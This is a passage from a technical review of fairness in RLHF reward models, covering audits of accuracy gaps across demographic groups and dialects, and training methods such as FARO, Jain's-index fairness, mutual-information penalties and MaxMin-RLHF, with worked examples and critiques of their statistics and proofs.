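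The offsets in a real network depend on its starting weights and on features of the text that influence its scores generally, so they are not random. For example, mathematical notation in a title might lower every score for that prompt. This could explain why several models favoured the same fields, especially if they share training data or started from the same language model. However, Eurus-RM-7b had a correlation of −0.74 with Nemotron, so it tended to give high averages to the fields that Nemotron scored low. The objection is weaker for models that learn from ratings of single responses, because such ratings fix the level of a score. One such model is ArmoRM, which builds its score from a regression on ratings.

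The normalised gap also changes when the same number is added to every score, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. If the field averages are spread evenly between 9 and 10, the gap is 1 and the overall average is 9.5, so the normalised gap is 11%. Subtracting 9 from every score raises it to 200%, and subtracting 10 makes it −200%. FsfairX's −112% means only that its average score was negative. The F-statistic is unaffected by such shifts, and by that measure Nemotron is the second least fair of the eight models. The two leading models therefore do not show that accuracy and fairness go together. Apart from Nemotron, the models fall in nearly the same order on F as on RewardBench, so there may be a real pattern, but offsets that differ between scores could still affect F.

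An auditor can remove the offsets by scoring at least two responses to each prompt. In the abstract test, the second response could be the same abstract with an error inserted, and the statistic would be how often the model scores the correct version higher in each field. Elle removed them in another way when comparing reward models with opinion surveys. For a survey question $q$ with possible answers $C$, the model's scores become a probability for each answer,

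$$P(\omega \mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{r(q,c)}},$$

and any constant added to all the answers cancels. The alignment between a model and a group is then 1 minus the distance between this distribution and the group's own answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Alignment with PRISM's participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B, and alignment varied more between models than between groups. Some of the difference between models may be an artefact of scale, because doubling all of a model's scores makes its distribution more extreme without changing any ranking. Scale is a less likely explanation for the order in which models favoured groups. On surveys of Americans, the seven models' rankings of the groups they matched best were similar for income (an average rank correlation of 0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), but much less similar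 for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30). Describing the target group in the prompt did not reliably correct the pattern.

### Accuracy for real raters

A reward model that matches a group's survey answers may still fail to predict which chatbot responses its members would choose. To test this, an auditor needs choices from people whose traits are on record, and PRISM is the main public source. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses from different language models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The models had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, which reduced the influence of length.

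Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, turned these ratings into comparisons and measured how often nine reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, ranked each pair as the participant had. This is the accuracy criterion, which prompt offsets do not affect. They grouped participants by each of nine traits and calculated the difference in accuracy between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups. The table gives the range of that difference across the nine models and the number of participants in the smallest group.

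| Trait | Accuracy gap, in percentage points | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 3 people |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 5 people |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 8 people |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 43 people |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 21 people |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 3 people |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 20 people |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 95 people |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 43 people |

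Li and colleagues name location, ethnicity and religion as the most important traits, but the evidence for religion is weaker than their table makes it look. PRISM has only three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, and the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across ten groups tends to be large when some groups are tiny. A rough calculation that treats every comparison as independent gives a gap of about 7 points from sampling noise alone, even if the model is equally accurate for all ten groups. The real noise would be greater, because each participant supplied dozens of comparisons and one person with unusual tastes can shift a small group's result.

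The evidence is stronger for location. Every location group has at least 43 people, and by the same calculation noise would produce a gap of about 2 points, whereas eight of the nine models had gaps between 5.1 and 8.1. The tests for those eight gave p-values below 0.00001, but they also treat comparisons from one person as independent, so they overstate the certainty. A better test would shuffle the location labels among participants many times, keeping each person's comparisons together, and count how often the gap was at least as large as the real one.

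Even a gap that passes this test may not come from the model, because some groups may rate less consistently than others. Kirk and colleagues asked participants both to rate and to rank the same four conversations, and the two answers agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials. A reward model can't reliably predict choices that people would not repeat. Auditors could ask a sample of people from each group to rate the same responses twice, then compare the model's accuracy for each group with how consistent that group's ratings were.

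In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if they were, for instance, Buddhist or retired, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, compared with −7.2 for a Buddhist. Every identity was given the same questions, so prompt offsets cancel, but the answers reflect GPT-4o's idea of a Buddhist, which may be inaccurate. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and that participant's actual conversations with four models, it picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time, where guessing would give 25%.

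A repair method called FaRM also uses these imitated answers. It fine-tunes the reward model to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. A second term in the loss keeps the parameters close to their original values. The average accuracy gap over the nine traits fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. Scores on the four parts of RewardBench also fell, by 3 to 6 points for the first model and by 5 to 11 for the second.

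Part of that improvement could be levelling down. A model that is right 66% of the time for one group and 60% for another has a gap of 6 points. If fine-tuning halves its advantage over guessing, which is right 50% of the time, accuracy falls to 58% and 55% and the gap narrows to 3 points. Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and may have fallen slightly for some others. But their results for the repaired models are averages over traits, so they do not show how much each group gained or lost.

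### The same content in two dialects

Another design avoids other differences between groups' prompts by changing only the feature under study. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and translated all three texts into African American Language using rules that its speakers had checked. They then tested 17 reward models on both versions.

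All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. In one item, the user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. One model correctly scored a refusal above a response revealing the PIN, but reversed its ranking when the translation dropped the word "is" from the question.

The models also tended to give higher scores to mainstream English when the content was the same. For machine-translated pairs the difference was large, between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear difference. The human-written pairs were mostly social media posts scored without a prompt, so they differ from normal input to a reward model. The contrast may also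 mean that the models were penalising awkward machine translation, as speakers had given part of the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Making equally clumsy changes to the mainstream texts would help to separate the effect of dialect from that of awkward wording.

A third test held the prompt fixed and varied the dialect of the response. When the prompt was in African American Language, every model scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in the user's dialect. Whether that is unfair depends on what users want, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American Language speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. The accuracy result is easier to interpret, because few people would want a chatbot's judgment about privacy to depend on the dialect of the question. But that result assumes that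 speakers of both dialects would choose the same response, since nobody collected new ratings for the translated texts.

### How well demographic traits predict preferences

Auditing by demographic group is most useful when people who share a trait also share preferences. The largest recent test of whether they do is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to pairs of chatbots and chose the better one. The paper ranks 28 chatbots using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The model estimates separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so that a difference that comes from age is not attributed to politics.

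A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. Age therefore matters, although ranks exaggerate small differences between chatbots that are nearly tied, as many in the lower half were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall with a probability of 95.6%, so the groups did not have wholly different favourites.

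*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports bigger shifts by region. Among its 21 language models, Llama-7b fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and Mistral-7b rose seven places when only those in Africa were. But PRISM has 57 participants in Asia and 114 in Africa, and the paper shows that rankings from 100 randomly chosen people are very noisy. The paper also simulates different panels choosing a single chatbot for the American participants. On average, panels of 100 white people chose better for the whole population than representative panels did, but worse for people who were not white. No chatbot was the favourite more than 45% of the time, even against only three others.

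Groups might also differ in what they ask, as Song and colleagues assume. In PRISM, 11% of the tested links between a trait and a conversation topic were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older people asked more about travel and elections, and women asked about gender more than men did. Still, 84% of clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample. One cluster on whether God exists contained seven religious and seven non-religious participants. People disagreed about the best response even when their prompts were nearly identical.

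None of these comparisons measures how much people differ within a group. PRISM's survey can be used to estimate this, because participants rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues tested whether those ratings differed between groups and found some extremely small p-values, including about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for gender and safety. With roughly 1,400 people, that p-value means gender accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people ranked on the safety question. Religion accounts for a similar share of the variation in how much people care about a chatbot reflecting their values. Even for these links, which are among the strongest in the data, about 95% of the variation is within groups.

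Some of the variation within groups is noise in the survey answers, but probably not all of it. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants their own descriptions of an ideal chatbot from two years earlier, and 92% said the description still reflected their preferences. So people of the same sex or religion seem to differ in lasting ways that an audit by trait would average out.

Traits have a similarly modest influence on people's judgments of fairness. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of often toxic comments that differed mainly in the group mentioned, such as Catholics or women. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other. Earlier raters had disagreed about the 1,500 pairs. People's own opinions differed significantly by age, politics and education, but not by gender or race. The odds of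 accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people whose education ended with high school as for graduates. If 30% of graduates accepted it, about 25% of people with a high-school education would.

Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on each group's answers to a related question, what the average American would say. If groups held distinct views, a classifier should do best on the group it was trained on, but it usually did not. For non-white participants, a classifier trained on white people's answers was 58.4% accurate and one trained on non-white people's answers was 55.6% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The training sets differed in size, which may explain part of the difference. Combining the classifiers by majority vote predicted answers significantly better than one pooled classifier for 9 of 24 combinations of traits, such as older white Democratic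 women, and significantly worse for none. The researchers suggest that giving each group equal weight may have helped. But voting among several models often improves accuracy anyway, and comparison with a vote among classifiers trained on random subsets of people would show how much the groups contributed.

Giving chatbots a user's traits has not made users rate them more highly either. Kirk and colleagues gave one set of participants a chatbot whose instructions included their age, gender, employment status and similar details. Those participants rated it 52 out of 100 on average, compared with about 59 for the unpersonalised chatbot in the experiment. Also adding a summary of each participant's past ratings and stated preferences brought the average to 59. The personalised chatbots wrote shorter replies, and their disadvantage in participants' rankings was no longer significant after adjustment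 for length. The traits themselves may therefore have done no harm, but they brought no visible benefit, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' results on predicting new people's ratings.

### Which statistic to use

Because several of these statistics look alike and measure different things, an auditor can start from the question and work back to the number.

| Question | Statistic | Main precaution |
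|---|---|---|
| Does a fixed score threshold reject more of one group's texts? | Share of each group's texts below the threshold | Check that the texts are equally good |
| Does the model rank responses as a group's members do? | Accuracy for each group | Use raters from the group, and leave out or merge tiny groups |
| Could chance explain the gap? | Permutation test on the gap | Shuffle people, not single comparisons |
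| Is the gap large enough to matter? | Gap in percentage points, with a confidence interval | Do not infer size from a p-value |
| Is one group simply harder to predict? | Accuracy compared with the group's agreement with itself | Have the same people rate some responses twice |
| Does dialect or a named identity change the result? | Difference between matched texts for the same prompt | Check that the rewriting has not made one text clumsier |
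| Whose opinions do the scores resemble? | Distance between score-based probabilities and survey answers | Check whether the result depends on the scale of the scores |
| Do demographic groups capture the differences between people? | Share of variation between groups, or gain in predicting new people | Separate lasting differences within groups from rating noise |

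## Training one reward model under a parity constraint

One way to reduce a gap between groups is to retrain the reward model under a constraint that keeps the gap small. Choi and colleagues developed such a method, Fairness Aware Reward Optimization (FARO), in a draft of November 2025 and a revised paper of February 2026. They argue that it is better than filtering the data, which does not guarantee a fair model, or adjusting a finished model's decision thresholds, which does not change the probabilities that policy training depends on.

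### How FARO works

A developer first chooses one of three statistics to equalise across demographic groups of raters. "Demographic parity" and "counterfactual fairness", both described earlier, average the probability the model gives to the response the rater chose. "Equalised odds" computes that average separately for the comparisons the model ranks correctly and those it ranks wrongly.

FARO uses the probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ instead of accuracy because the probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, as gradient descent, the standard training method, requires. A small change in the parameters usually leaves every ranking, and therefore accuracy, unchanged, so the gradient of accuracy is usually zero.

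Let $q_i$ be the chosen statistic for group $i$, and let $p$ be the number of groups. FARO makes group 1 the reference and compares every other group with it:

$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i \quad \text{for } i = 2,\dots,p.$$

Three genders and three kinds of employment status make nine combined groups. Comparing every pair would take 36 constraints, while comparing each group with the reference takes 8. Using only these 8 gives a weaker guarantee, because two groups that are each within 0.05 of the reference can be 0.10 apart. A developer who wants no gap above $\tau$ can set every $\gamma_i$ to $\tau/2$.

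FARO then turns the constraints into penalties. The combined objective, called a Lagrangian, is

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \sum_j \lambda_j\, c_j(\phi),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $c_j$ is the amount by which the model exceeds tolerance $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of that penalty. All the weights start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. After each round the algorithm raises the weight of every broken constraint in proportion to the excess, lowers the weights of constraints that the model meets with room to spare, and keeps each weight between 0 and a cap $R$. It then trains the reward model again with the new weights. After $T$ rounds it returns the average of the $T$ sets of parameters.

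In the 80/20 example, ordinary training gives response 1 a probability of 0.74. The average probability on the chosen response is then 0.69 for group A and 0.31 for group B, a gap of 0.38. Suppose the developer allows a gap of at most 0.1. Training then raises the penalty weight to about 0.45, where the model gives response 1 a probability of 0.56 and the averages are 0.55 for group A and 0.45 for group B.

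### Parity in probability and parity in accuracy

The constrained model in this example still ranks response 1 first for everybody, so it matches 90% of A's choices and 10% of B's, as before. The gap in accuracy is 80 points, while the gap in probability, which Choi and colleagues describe as an upper bound on the true violation, is 10. Both statistics measure how well the model predicts a group's choices, but a developer who needs equal accuracy has to check accuracy separately.

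With a KL weight of 0.2 and a reference model that gives the two responses equally often, the constraint lowers the policy's share of response 1 from 99.5% to about 78%. At a weight of 0.1, the constrained policy gives response 1 about 93% of the time, so a tolerance that looks strict for the reward model can permit a very uneven policy.

In this example, a shared model can meet the constraint exactly only by scoring the two responses equally. Choi and colleagues also allow an "attribute-aware" version, which takes the group as an input and would therefore be a simple personalised reward model. It could give each group's favoured response a probability of 0.9. The average would then be 0.82 for both groups, which also meets the constraint exactly.

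The equalised odds constraint has a bigger problem. Equalised odds normally means equal error rates across groups, but the February paper averages separately over the pairs the model ranked correctly and those it ranked incorrectly. The ordinary pooled model in the 80/20 example passes this test perfectly. For both A and B, it gives the chosen response a probability of 0.74 when its ranking is right and 0.26 when it is wrong. The groups differ only in how often the model is right, which the statistic does not measure. The statistic can still detect a model that is more confident about one group than another.

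In Choi and colleagues' November draft, the averages depend on the human label instead. But each stored pair lists the chosen response first, so every pair has the same label and the constraint is equivalent to the parity constraint.

### The certificate and the smallest group

Choi and colleagues prove a bound, which they call a certificate, on how far the finished model can violate its constraints on new data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the violation is at most

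$$\rho \;+\; C_1\,R\,T^{-1/2} \;+\; C_2\,\big(n_{\min}^{-1}\,\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\big)^{1/2},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ collect the remaining factors. The error $\rho$ comes from stopping each round of training before it reaches the exact optimum, and the middle term shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A developer can reduce both with more computing time. The last term is statistical, and only more data from the smallest group, of size $n_{\min}$, will reduce it.

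The smallest group matters because its average is the noisiest. Suppose one group supplies 10,000 independent comparisons and another 100. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts a fixed model's average within about 0.014 of its true value for the large group and within 0.14 for the small one, with 95% confidence in each case. The true gap between the groups could therefore be more than 0.1 even if the measured gap is zero, and more ratings from the large group would not change that. Comparisons from the same person are not independent, so for PRISM's three Sikh participants the bound would allow almost any gap.

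The certificate is weaker than it appears from its formula. It has no term for the flexibility of the model, which bounds of this kind normally include because a large network can satisfy a constraint on the comparisons it was trained on and break it on others. The proof also assumes that the group statistics are convex functions of the parameters, so that averaging the parameters from all the rounds cannot make a violation worse. The statistics are not convex for neural networks, and averaging two networks trained from different random starting points can produce one that performs worse than either. The November draft lets developers keep the best single round instead, but the proof covers only the average.

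The cap $R$ must also be high enough, a condition the formula does not include. In the 80/20 example, the penalty weight has to reach 0.45, so with a cap of 0.1 the gap would stay at about 0.33 however long training ran, even though $R/\sqrt T$ would shrink towards zero. A developer would get better evidence by measuring the gap on comparisons from raters who are not in the training data.

### From the reward model to the policy

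Two further results concern the policy. Let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the largest gap between groups under policy $\pi$. The drift bound is

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta) \le \Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy trained with KL weight $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, the policy moves further from the reference model and the bound loosens. A gap between probabilities can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty once the divergence reaches 0.5. In the 80/20 example with ordinary training and a weight of 0.2, the divergence is already 0.66. The bound also holds for any reward model, fair or unfair, so it limits the harm from policy training without showing any benefit from FARO.

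The transfer theorem does compare the two kinds of reward model. It starts from the same reference model and the same $\beta$, and concludes that

$$\Delta(\pi_\beta^{\text{fair}}) \le \Delta(\pi_\beta^{\text{plain}}) + \varepsilon_T,$$

where $\varepsilon_T$ is the slack left over from training. Even if this holds, the policy from the constrained reward model need not be fair. If ordinary training leads to a gap of 0.8, a constrained policy with the same gap satisfies the theorem.

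The proof depends on the claim that a smaller violation in the reward model always produces a smaller one in the policy. The November draft listed this as an assumption, while the February paper derives it from the formula for the best policy. The formula shows that a larger difference in scores gives a larger difference in probability for a single pair of responses, but it does not follow that group averages behave the same way. Suppose groups A and B ask different questions, each with two responses that the reference model gives equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows, for each group, the average probability of the response its members prefer.

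| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.6 on every question | 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0 |
| Policy trained on model 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.7 on every question | 0.6 on every question | 0.10 |
| Policy trained on model 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Model 1 satisfies parity perfectly but produces much the less fair of the two policies. Its errors on half of B's questions cancelled out in the average, but policy training turned them into near-certain failures. The theorem's conclusion can therefore fail without its assumption, and a developer has to test the policy as well as the reward model.

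Choi and colleagues also prove that some settings of the tolerances and $\beta$ are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting improves error or fairness without worsening the other. This is reassuring about the mathematics, but it would also be true of a poor method, because even a bad set of options contains some that are Pareto-optimal within that set.

### Training on raters and testing on stereotypes

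The cleanest experiment with FARO uses US census data rather than language, and the task is to predict whether someone has a job. The parity version had a gap of 0.007, compared with 0.037 for an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary classifier, a difference within the margin of error. For equalised odds, the gap fell from 0.112 to 0.073, but the first figure had an uncertainty of 0.132, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

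Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small open language models. They then had each reward model choose answers to questions from BBQ, a benchmark for stereotypes. When a BBQ question is ambiguous, the right answer is that the text does not give enough information. A bias score above zero means the wrong answers tend to match the stereotype.

The evaluation also used HolisticBias, a set of prompts that mention many kinds of identity. The language model wrote ten responses to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of that response. The last column of the table shows this toxicity divided by the toxicity of responses taken directly from the language model, so a lower ratio is better.

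| Model | Version | Bias score, ambiguous BBQ | Accuracy, ambiguous BBQ | Toxicity ratio, HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Original | 14.73 | 63.91% | 0.712 |
| | Parity | 6.81 | 63.20% | 0.462 |
| | Equalised odds | 12.96 | 63.72% | 0.193 |
| | Counterfactual | 10.55 | 62.86% | 0.356 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 11.91 | 42.14% | 1.007 |
| | Parity | 9.15 | 46.55% | 0.947 |
| | Equalised odds | 10.86 | 44.01% | 0.925 |
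| | Counterfactual | 9.01 | 45.92% | 0.995 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Original | 11.44 | 58.97% | 0.945 |
| | Parity | 9.11 | 59.18% | 0.906 |
| | Equalised odds | 10.87 | 57.66% | 0.911 |
| | Counterfactual | 8.04 | 58.91% | 0.935 |

Every constrained version has a lower bias score and toxicity ratio than the original, usually with little change in accuracy. Gemma's bias score drops the most, from 14.73 to 6.81 under the parity constraint, while its accuracy falls by 0.7 points.

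It is hard to tell how much of the reduction in bias came from the constraints, because the original models were not trained on PRISM and the comparison does not include a reward model trained on PRISM without a constraint. Ordinary training on people's choices might have reduced the bias by itself. Also, the original Gemma's BBQ scores came from published results, whereas Choi and colleagues ran the test themselves on the constrained versions.

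Of the constraints tested, equalised odds gave the smallest improvement on BBQ for all three models but the best toxicity ratio for two of them. This would be surprising if both tests measured the benefits of parity, but less so if much of the change came from PRISM or from chance.

A more basic problem is that the constraints and the tests concern different people. The constraints apply to groups of raters in PRISM, while BBQ and HolisticBias test for bias about people described in a text. A model can be fair to the raters and unfair to the people described, or the reverse, so the lower BBQ scores do not show that the constrained models serve women as well as they serve men.

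Choi and colleagues report that violations of the trained constraints fell by between 0.05 and 0.55, but they do not give the final levels or say how each group's accuracy changed. The gains could therefore include levelling down, since the constraint, unlike maximin training, does not act directly on the worst-off group's result. The missing test is to train two reward models on the same PRISM data, one with the constraint and one without, and compare their accuracy for each group of new raters. Repeating the comparison with policies trained on the two models would test the transfer theorem.

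### Reward as a resource to share out

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, start from a different idea of fairness, which engineers use when they divide a network's capacity among its users. The resource here is the margin $a_i = r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)$, the lead that the reward model gives the chosen response in comparison $i$. One way to measure how evenly a model spreads its margins over $n$ comparisons is Jain's index,

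$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The index equals 1 when all the margins are equal and positive, and $1/n$ when only one of the $n$ comparisons has a nonzero margin. Two margins of 3 and two of 1 give 64/80, or 0.8. Training either subtracts a multiple of an index of this kind from the usual loss or multiplies the loss by a power of the index. As printed, the formula for the second method would favour uneven margins, because a lower index makes the loss smaller. The code presumably differs from the formula, since the scores in the experiments became more even.

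The method needs no demographic labels, and Ouyang and colleagues use it mainly to reduce length bias and category bias rather than demographic disparities. Length bias is a tendency to score longer responses higher. Category bias is a difference in scores between types of data, such as the "helpful" and "harmless" halves of HH-RLHF. An ordinary reward model scored responses in the helpful half much higher on average, and the two fair models brought the score distributions closer together. Accuracy on HH-RLHF hardly changed, at 73.8% for the ordinary model and 73.6% and 74.0% for the fair models.

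Average scores for different prompts are a doubtful measure, as the audit of academic fields showed. The new loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so it does not act on those averages directly. It encourages equal margins, which can conflict with calibration. If 95% of people prefer the favoured response on one prompt and 55% do on another, the Bradley–Terry margins should be 2.9 and 0.2. A model that evens them out loses information about which preferences are strong.

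The approach may still produce better chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges responses, the length-adjusted win rate of policies based on Llama 3 rose from 16.7% to 20.5% and 21.1%. The evidence that the approach makes models fairer to people is much weaker. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs more and less stereotyped sentences, the fair models scored the two kinds more similarly, but compressing all of a model's scores would produce the same change. Ouyang and colleagues also distinguish their sense of fairness from social bias.

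### Penalising information about sensitive categories

Another proposal is to make the scores uninformative about a sensitive category $b$. The mutual information

$$I(r;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(r,b)}{p(r)\,p(b)}\right]$$

measures how much one can learn about the category from the score $r$, and is zero only if the two are independent. *GUARD* (2025) and *Idea: Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* both propose adding it to training as a penalty. They do so through adversarial training, in which the reward model learns to defeat an opponent that tries to detect the category. Both report nearly neutral results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and improvement across 19 categories of PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful content.

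Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, work out a method of this type in detail, called DIR. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict an attribute $b_i$ from $h_i$, the reward model's internal representation of comparison $i$. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b_i \mid h_i)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\big],$$

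where $b_j$ belongs to a comparison picked at random. It is large when the classifier fits the true attribute much better than a random one. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model to reduce the penalty. If the classifier is weak, the penalty can be small even though the information is still there.

DIR was tested on style, not demographic groups. After researchers planted a preference for bold text in the training data, an ordinary reward model scored the bold version of a response higher 89% of the time, while a model trained with DIR did so 51% of the time. Length bias was harder to remove, and the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.533 to 0.468.

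Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested a related penalty based on demographic terms in texts. They also included an ordinary reward model for comparison, which FARO's experiments lack. They sorted 35,567 HH-RLHF examples into 60 bins by the terms they contained and penalised differences between the bins' score distributions. They asked the resulting policies questions such as whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 and 0.058 with two versions of the penalty. But on questions that only implied the person's gender, the score rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under one version and fell to 0.070 under the other.

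Independence makes sense for the transplant question if the patient's race is irrelevant to the right answer. It makes less sense when response quality differs between categories. If responses about weapons are more harmful than responses about insults, a reward model should score them lower, and penalising that difference in scores would make the model less accurate.

Making scores independent of the rater's group also does not ensure that a model serves each group well. In the 80/20 example, A and B compare the same two responses, so the pair of scores contains no information about which group was asked. The penalty would therefore be zero even though the model matched only 10% of B's choices. A developer could instead penalise information about the group in the probability the model gives to the chosen response. This would be a stricter form of FARO's parity constraint because it would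 compare the groups' whole distributions, not just their averages.

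## Training for the worst-off group

Maximin training tries to raise the welfare of whichever group currently has the least, whereas a parity constraint limits the gap between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues brought this approach to RLHF in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. Their method sorts raters into preference groups and trains a reward model for each. It then trains one policy for everybody, always favouring the group with the lowest average reward.

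### The impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues first prove that a single reward model cannot serve distinct groups well. They measure a group's loss by its alignment gap, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the group's own best policy, with the KL penalty included. For a minority $u$ that supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the data, this gap has a lower bound that grows with $\epsilon_u(1-\eta_u)$, where $\epsilon_u$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's.

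The proof relies on the fact that pooled training averages the groups' probabilities. With two groups, the average differs from group $u$'s own probability by $1-\eta_u$ times the difference between the groups. In the 80/20 example, this gap is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for B and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for A. Different probabilities require different scores, which lead to a different best policy. Each group's objective has a single peak, so any policy other than the group's own best one gives a lower value. The last line of the published proof omits a square, so the size of the bound is unreliable, but its direction is right.

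For a known policy $\pi$, the gap is exactly $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$, where $\pi_u$ is the group's own best policy. In the 80/20 example, with a KL weight of $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference model that gives both responses equally often, A loses about 0.005 under the pooled policy and B loses about 2.18. Each group's own reward model scores the two responses only 2.20 apart, so B loses almost as much as it could.

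The theorem supports maximin less than it seems to, because any single policy leaves a gap for at least one of two groups that disagree. If a policy gives the two responses equally often, each group has a loss of 0.96. Maximin shares the loss more evenly, but raises the average loss across the population from 0.44 to 0.96.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't require the developer to know which group a rater belongs to. It infers the groups by expectation–maximisation, a standard way of fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. Each round then has two steps:

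1. For each rater, the algorithm multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that rater's choices. It assigns the rater to the model with the highest product.
2. It retrains each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The rounds continue until the assignments stop changing. The method needs several choices from each rater. Even if the two reward models in the 80/20 example were already correct, assigning each rater based on a single choice would put 10% of them in the wrong group. Using five choices per rater would reduce that to less than 1%.

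The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model. At each step the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, picks the lowest, and updates the policy to raise it. If another group falls behind as a result, the next update favours that group. Users receive the same policy whatever their group, so nobody has to classify them.

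Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on the film-review task with GPT-2, where a single reward model had led to reviews too long for the minority. The maximin policy's reviews were both positive and short.

Their larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and raters simulated by GPT-4. It covered three pairs of groups, and the two groups in each pair had opposite preferences. For each pair, 60 simulated raters supplied training data, and expectation–maximisation had assigned all of them to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged, by each group's standard, how often each trained policy's response beat the original model's. The ratios in the table give the mix of raters whose data trained the single reward model, with the majority's preference listed first in each pair.

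| Preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for a schoolchild | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Only for PhD students | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Concise | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Very informative | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Friendly and funny | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Unfriendly | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The second group in each pair did 10 to 15 points better under MaxMin-RLHF than under the 10:1 reward model, and the first group did not do visibly worse. However, the groups used for MaxMin-RLHF were apparently equal in size, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 column, where the advantage is 2 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The same policy also won by two opposite standards, but a response can hardly be both simpler and more specialised than the original,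 so general improvements in quality probably explain part of the gain.

### Reweighting groups without a reward model

Training several reward models and then a policy is expensive. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-case idea to direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They minimise the largest of the groups' losses,

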